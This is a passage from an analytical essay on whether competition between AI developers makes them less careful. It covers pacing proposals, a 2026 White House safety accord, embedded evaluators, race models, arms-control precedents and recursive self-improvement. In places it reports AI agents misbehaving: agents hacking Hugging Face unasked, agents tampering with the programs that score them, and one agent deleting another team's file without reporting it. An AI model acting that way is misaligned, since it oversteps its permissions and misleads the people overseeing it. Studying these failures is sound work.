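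Although a company's ambitions are not its government's, it would be inconsistent to count OpenAI's aims and ignore Alibaba's, because the American race also runs mainly through companies. Giving models away can be a sensible tactic for a company that is behind, because it takes customers from the leader. We can learn little about a secret project from public conduct, though a large one would need chips that China has trouble getting.

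On balance, the doubters seem right about the Chinese government's aims so far. But premise 1 is only about what rivals expect, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow development but did not call for a slowdown.

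Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

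Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

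Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators who work alongside its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

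Within twenty-four hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI had all backed Amodei's call for restraint. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Strictly speaking, this is a trust dilemma, since in a prisoner's dilemma each company would do better to keep going even if it were sure the other would slow down.

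The companies' statements do not show which of the two games they are in. In both games, everyone prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race, so even a company that planned to cheat would have welcomed Amodei's essay. It is better evidence when a company gives something up alone, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. These steps count against a strict reading of premise 2, on which no rival ever holds back alone. They do not show that a rival would stop alone for long enough to matter, and the pressure to keep going is strong. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and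 buildings could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027.

President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity two days after the weekend's agreement began to form, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). But on 29 September he gathered technology leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

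The pact provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. As Basu points out, the *New York Times* reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, the kind of failure that self-policing would have to prevent.

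Trump's position has changed less than the accord might suggest. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, he told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

### A speed limit and a ceiling

On 30 November Amodei, OpenAI and the British prime minister each published a proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

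Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to research how to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the 14 days are almost worthless. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's present commitment to wait 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. The proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which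 is about the lower half of that range. Even these figures are generous, because the company can continue its research with the older model during the wait.

OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI may become. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki, the chief scientist, had suggested such limits a week earlier, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of a text. OpenAI tests this on internal code that it keeps out of the training data, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

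The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain about the next fragment of text, fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Pachocki wants developers not to cross a first limit on the loss scale until their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

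Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They want developers to agree on safeguards before each further step, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also want competition to continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. They add that OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluating its top models came "at a real competitive cost". They name no outside body to check whether a company had respected a limit.

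Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He objected that each company measures its loss on its own code, so nobody can compare losses between companies. He also argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they reward the model for high-scoring outputs, and warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, show how much the later stage can add. Both have a loss near 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

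Arms control has run into the same difficulty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers they had, and both then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on AI would have to cover every important way of making a model more capable, or developers would shift to competing on whatever it left out.

The British proposal is broader and vaguer, and sets no limit on capability or speed that anyone could yet measure. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial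 use. It is the only one of the three proposals that would start with governments outside the United States.

### What outsiders can check

These announcements range from opinions to completed actions, and it is easy to give them all the same weight.

| Step | How firm it was in early December 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| A slower industry | Company heads support it but have agreed on no rate | Nothing yet |
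| The White House accord | Six companies have signed a voluntary pact | Whether the companies have outside evaluators and board oversight |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI reports that it happened | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic has committed to it as an experiment | Whether it kept the promise, if evaluators can see which models do research |
| A shared limit on perplexity | OpenAI has proposed it | Scores that each company gets on its own private code |

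Of the proposed measures, embedded evaluators have been put into practice the most. In September Amodei said that every frontier company should have them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. By October six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had employee-like access to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

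Evaluators with this kind of access could establish some facts fairly well. For example, they could learn from internal records and staff whether Anthropic used a new model for AI research in the model's first 14 days. They could not certify that a much more capable model is safe, because by Hubinger's and Pachocki's own accounts nobody yet knows how to do that. METR works inside both companies, so in principle it could also tell each whether the other was keeping its commitments, which is the assurance both sides need in a trust dilemma. But neither arrangement extends to Chinese developers, and the companies decide how much of METR's findings their rivals may read.

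Karpf expects the arrangement to fail even inside one company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects pay to cause problems. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's funders pay evaluators a matching salary, the evaluators become less independent. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

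The published terms address part of this, since Anthropic has given up its veto over reports, but they do not address revocation. Amodei's November proposal would address it if Congress adopted it, because the law would then require evaluators and a company could not dismiss them.

### Capture, self-policing and China

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by demanding tests that only large companies can afford. Karpf makes a similar charge, arguing that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. Sacks thinks the voluntary accord is enough, but Karpf wants stronger government enforcement and considers it a mistake to let the industry design the system. New York Assemblymember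 Alex Bores similarly warned that technology companies have often said one thing and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite.

Anthropic's conduct gives the critics some support. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that would have overridden some state laws on AI. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and would change (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both the states and the lawsuits. Amodei's positions would be odd for a company seeking only comfortable rules.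 A proposal can help its maker and still be right, so it is better to judge the rules by what they would require.

The objection about China is more serious, and Amodei shares much of it. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States can limit how fast its companies develop AI without losing its lead if it restrains China through chip controls, and he supports three bills that would tighten those controls. But he also wants to cooperate with China on safety, and he applauds the White House for taking steps toward a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents.

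Whether this works depends on the size of the American lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of a three-month lead only if all American progress stopped during it. Progress would continue, so less of the lead would be lost, and a wider lead in unreleased models would make a wait easier to absorb. But Chinese developers could keep closing the gap with each new generation of models unless the chip controls slowed them too. The controls may also make cooperation harder, since China can reasonably see them as an attempt to keep it behind.

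Häggström objects that these proposals would slow development far too little. He compares the developers to drivers going 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after the November essay. He wants them to stop the car. Martin describes a fatalism in the industry that makes stopping sound impractical, a belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will. Vinge made the same assumption in 1993, but history only partly supports it.

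### Earlier cases of restraint

Rivals have limited nuclear testing without trusting each other much. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries can detect such explosions from far away, so nobody had to let inspectors in. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the superpowers went on testing underground for decades. France and China did not sign, and both carried out atmospheric tests, China from 1964 and France from 1966.

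The three governments thus restricted only the tests they could detect, and the contest continued underground. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, because a training run produces no fallout and from outside looks much like any other work in a data centre. The timing would also differ, because the signatories of 1963 already had working weapons and gave up little by accepting a partial ban. A limit on superintelligence would have to be agreed before anyone had it, while companies were earning money from each step toward it.

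The United States gave up biological weapons alone when President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and that American research might help poorer countries to build their own. This is an exception to premise 2, but premise 1 explains it, because the prize was small and therefore easy to give up. If governments came to believe that a lead in AI was worth little, or that nobody could control what the winner built, they might also stop alone.

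The treaty that followed, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is less encouraging. It contained no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at sites that also did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of cheating under a ban on superintelligence. Cheating did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, but he thinks a secret AI programme could give a country one.

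Some American proposals for AI also resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The United States offered to give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Amodei likewise wants talks with China while the United States keeps its advantage in chips. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles, and put more hope in countries sharing safety research without agreeing on limits. They cite as a precedent permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Soviet Union about them during the Cold War because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its bombs. But unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes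 AI follow instructions reliably could also make a rival's AI more useful.

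## Whether competition makes developers less careful

Premise 3 holds only if care slows a developer down and falling behind makes it lose something that it would keep if it had no rivals. Another month of testing delays a release, and a rival may use that month to take customers. But some care makes up for the delay, because a model that reliably does what its users ask is easier to sell. Competition could therefore make developers neglect some dangers and work harder on others.

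### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level alone.

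A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ on average. It also loses ε/n on average, because it wins one time in n, and when it wins, its AI is ε more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − µ/(en).

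With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Extra teams raise the risk because a team's own carelessness can cause harm only if that team wins. With five teams, that happens only a fifth of the time, but carelessness improves a team's chances of winning as much as before. Halving the enmity (e) removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 percent with five. A lone team would choose complete safety because it cannot lose, so rivalry accounts for all the danger in this model.

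The formulas also show what happens when teams know more about each other:

| Teams, enmity and capability range | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

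The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close can't take much care without risking its lead. More teams generally increase the risk, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, for example, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. This happens because only weak teams take chances in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

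In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their rivals' released models within days, so the last column probably describes their situation better. This creates a problem for the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have let in, because checking that a rival keeps its promises may also reveal how far along the rival is.

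Later models give more support for openness. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, though those that discover a narrow one drastically cut safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

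### How the number of developers matters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the risk that it ends in catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would harm every company, whichever one caused it.

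If more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects that reaching AGI will do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

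When there are fewer companies than the same critical number, giving each of them more computing power or money can make AGI safer, because they spend part of it on safety. It makes AGI more dangerous when there are more companies than that. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few companies are developing it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

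*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result about the number of competitors. It analyses competitors whose activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and further ones make everybody less reckless. How far they all go depends only on the most reckless of them. In both models, competition is more dangerous than a single developer, but the models differ in the effect of adding a third or a tenth competitor. A government therefore cannot determine from theory alone whether reducing six frontier developers to three would help.

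The companies in these models hurry because there is a prize for being first and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effects of these two reasons using an example of three companies, with some numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The companies start with AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting their research, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1 percent risk. On average, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is only 25 percent.

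Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the exact figures mean little, but two comparisons are useful. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the companies remain free to race. And when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Rivals also slow down in the Chicago model when one company credibly commits to caution. A careful company can thus do some good by example, but much less than a rule that binds every company.

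### An experiment and a panel of experts

All these models assume that developers respond to incentives as the mathematics predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved a player 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

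Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 60 percent made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 90 percent. The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

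This fits premise 3, but it is weak evidence. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment. Every player was also in a race, so we can't tell how careful the same people would have been alone. On the other hand, a player's setbacks hurt only that player, while an AI company's would also hurt other people, so companies may be even less careful.

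Many experts consider the danger serious. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Those who rated it gave an average chance of 16.6 percent that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

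The estimate fell to about 7 percent on the assumption that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, one of the largest reductions for any risk. The experts may think competition is easier to manage than most other risks, although a higher initial estimate also has more room to fall. They rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. Because the study defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems, the ratings show how bad experts expect the effect in premise 3 to be, but aren't independent evidence that it exists. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

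### Rivals in the companies' safety policies

The leading developers publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and several of these policies allow exceptions based on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards required for high-risk models, and a provision added in April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

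Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had similarly written in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic said it might loosen this commitment substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also press the American government to regulate.

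In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing.

This is the most direct evidence for premise 3, because the companies name rivals as a reason for accepting weaker rules. They could be using competition as an excuse to drop promises that had become inconvenient, and the weaker rules allow them to weaken safeguards but don't show that they have done so. Anthropic has also taken on new restrictions since then, including its 14-day wait. Still, over two and a half years its policy moved steadily away from a promise to stop regardless of what others did.

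The usual defence of these exceptions is that one company protects nobody by withholding a capability that people can get elsewhere. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist can use another model if the first refuses to help. It is a poor argument for loss of control, because a second system that might escape is an additional danger. And if every company reserves the right to relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them, much as in Polborn's model.

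The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true. Shorter tests would be harmless if they caught the same problems, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

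### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make developers more careful. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company sets a good example and the others feel pressure to follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, also accepts that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety.

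Customers give developers one reason to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent change its files or spend its money has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions and admits mistakes. As agents do more work without supervision, unreliability costs businesses more, so competition for these customers rewards at least some of the research that also helps people keep control of AI.

Developers also have a reason to be careful because a company whose model caused a disaster could face lawsuits, lose its customers and provoke strict new laws. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies realised that one careless operator could ruin them all, and within the year they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI companies may draw the same lesson from a serious accident if it comes early enough and is small enough to recover from.

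Theorists disagree about how far fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain companies by itself. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that care only about profit and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it may grow as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and a company at the front has reason to wait for safety research to catch up, even without a law or agreement. At intermediate levels they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

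In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race to deploy, because all the players face the same loss whoever causes it. The two results differ because companies can lower their own risk by holding back in the first model but not in the second. The second model fits a company that believes its rivals will build the dangerous system anyway, and Kaplan's explanation suggests that Anthropic believed this. Legal liability could still deter such a company, because liability falls only on whoever caused the harm.

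Amodei's favourite example of the race to the top is about hiring. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that Anthropic had attracted researchers by investing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, before the field had any commercial use. Other companies then set up their own interpretability teams. Anthropic lost its hiring advantage, but Amodei considered this a good result because it made the whole industry safer and meant Anthropic had to find a new way to stand out.

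Safety policies spread in the same way. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. The exceptions based on what rivals do also spread, from Anthropic in 2024 to Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025.

The race to the top should work best against faults that customers notice and suffer from. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on people who neither make nor use it, such as those shown in intimate images made without their consent. Loss of control to superintelligence would also harm bystanders, and it would come after years of good sales. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little evidence on how well the companies'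 voluntary measures work in the long run.

### How often competing agents cheat

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures that let outsiders compare how often the companies' AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. For these figures, called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent whose task was to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

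| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). One purpose of the tracker is to help businesses judge the risks of using a particular model. If buyers act on the results, companies whose models cheat often will lose sales, which is how the race to the top is supposed to work.

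The figures are evidence against the crudest version of premise 3, in which competition lowers every developer to the same poor standard. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as hard as any two companies in the industry, and their agents cheated least. A competing company evidently has a lot of freedom to reduce cheating if it wants to and knows how.

But the figures don't show how careful these companies would be without rivals, because all of them have rivals. They also don't isolate the effect of competitive pressure. Google developed both of its models under the same competition, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. The companies ranked differently when Britain's AI Security Institute tested earlier models on cybersecurity tasks. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11 to 14 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier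 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute attributes much of the variation to the techniques that developers use in training.

The pattern is also compatible with premise 3. A company near the front may be able to take precautions, while one that is behind cuts corners to catch up, as the players in the experiment tended to do. Cheating also annoys customers who discover it, so a company would want to reduce it even if it neglected dangers that hurt only other people. But customers may often not discover it, since the institute found that models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

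A better study would follow a single company as the competitive pressure on it changed. It could check, for instance, whether the company shortens its safety tests when a rival is about to release a model. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to get the records for such a comparison.

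## How AI that does AI research could lead to superintelligence

Premise 4, that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, rests on recursive self-improvement. AI does part of the work of building its successor, so the successor arrives sooner or is better than it would have been with human effort alone. That successor can then do more of the work of building the next one. If this continues, people do a shrinking share of the research, and AI could far surpass human ability in much less time than it took to reach it.

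### Why rivals would use the loop

Even a developer that doesn't believe in superintelligence has reason to want AI that does research, because good researchers are scarce and expensive, and a company can instead run more copies of a model it already owns. The copies could design chips, make training more efficient, or rewrite the software through which a model uses its tools. Companies have already started using models for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. If one company uses AI to improve its AI and another refuses, the second falls further behind every month, so each has a reason to do it even if both would rather go slowly.

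The loop could also widen a small lead. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and AI makes research ten times as fast at both. The second company is still three months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in three months as human researchers would in two and a half years. The gap in capability therefore grows, even though the second company takes the same steps three months later. The effect is strongest if the leader doesn't release its best model, because rivals could use a released model for their own research.

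### The standard growth model

Researchers often describe the loop with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the starting speed. Doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress if the exponent r is above 1, and less than doubles it if r is below 1.

Ord traces recent versions of the model to a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones, in which dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β). Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The two exponents describe what slows research down:

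- λ, which is at most 1, measures how far extra researchers help when they work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 41 percent more, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- β, which is above 0, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.3, if technology doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by 19 percent.

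When AI does the research, research labour (L) grows with the technology, rather than only as fast as companies can hire people. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals computing power times A. With computing power fixed, the exponent on A in Jones's equation becomes r = 1 + λ − β. A's percentage growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

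For example, suppose capability A starts at 1, with k = 1 per year and λ = 0.5. If β is 0.3, then r is 1.2 and capability after t years is 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5, which reaches infinity at year 5. If β is 0.7, then r is 0.8 and capability is (1 + 0.2t)^5, which is 32 at year 5.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
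| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into five years. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. Capability still rises 32-fold over those five years, but growth slows from 100 percent a year to 50 percent.

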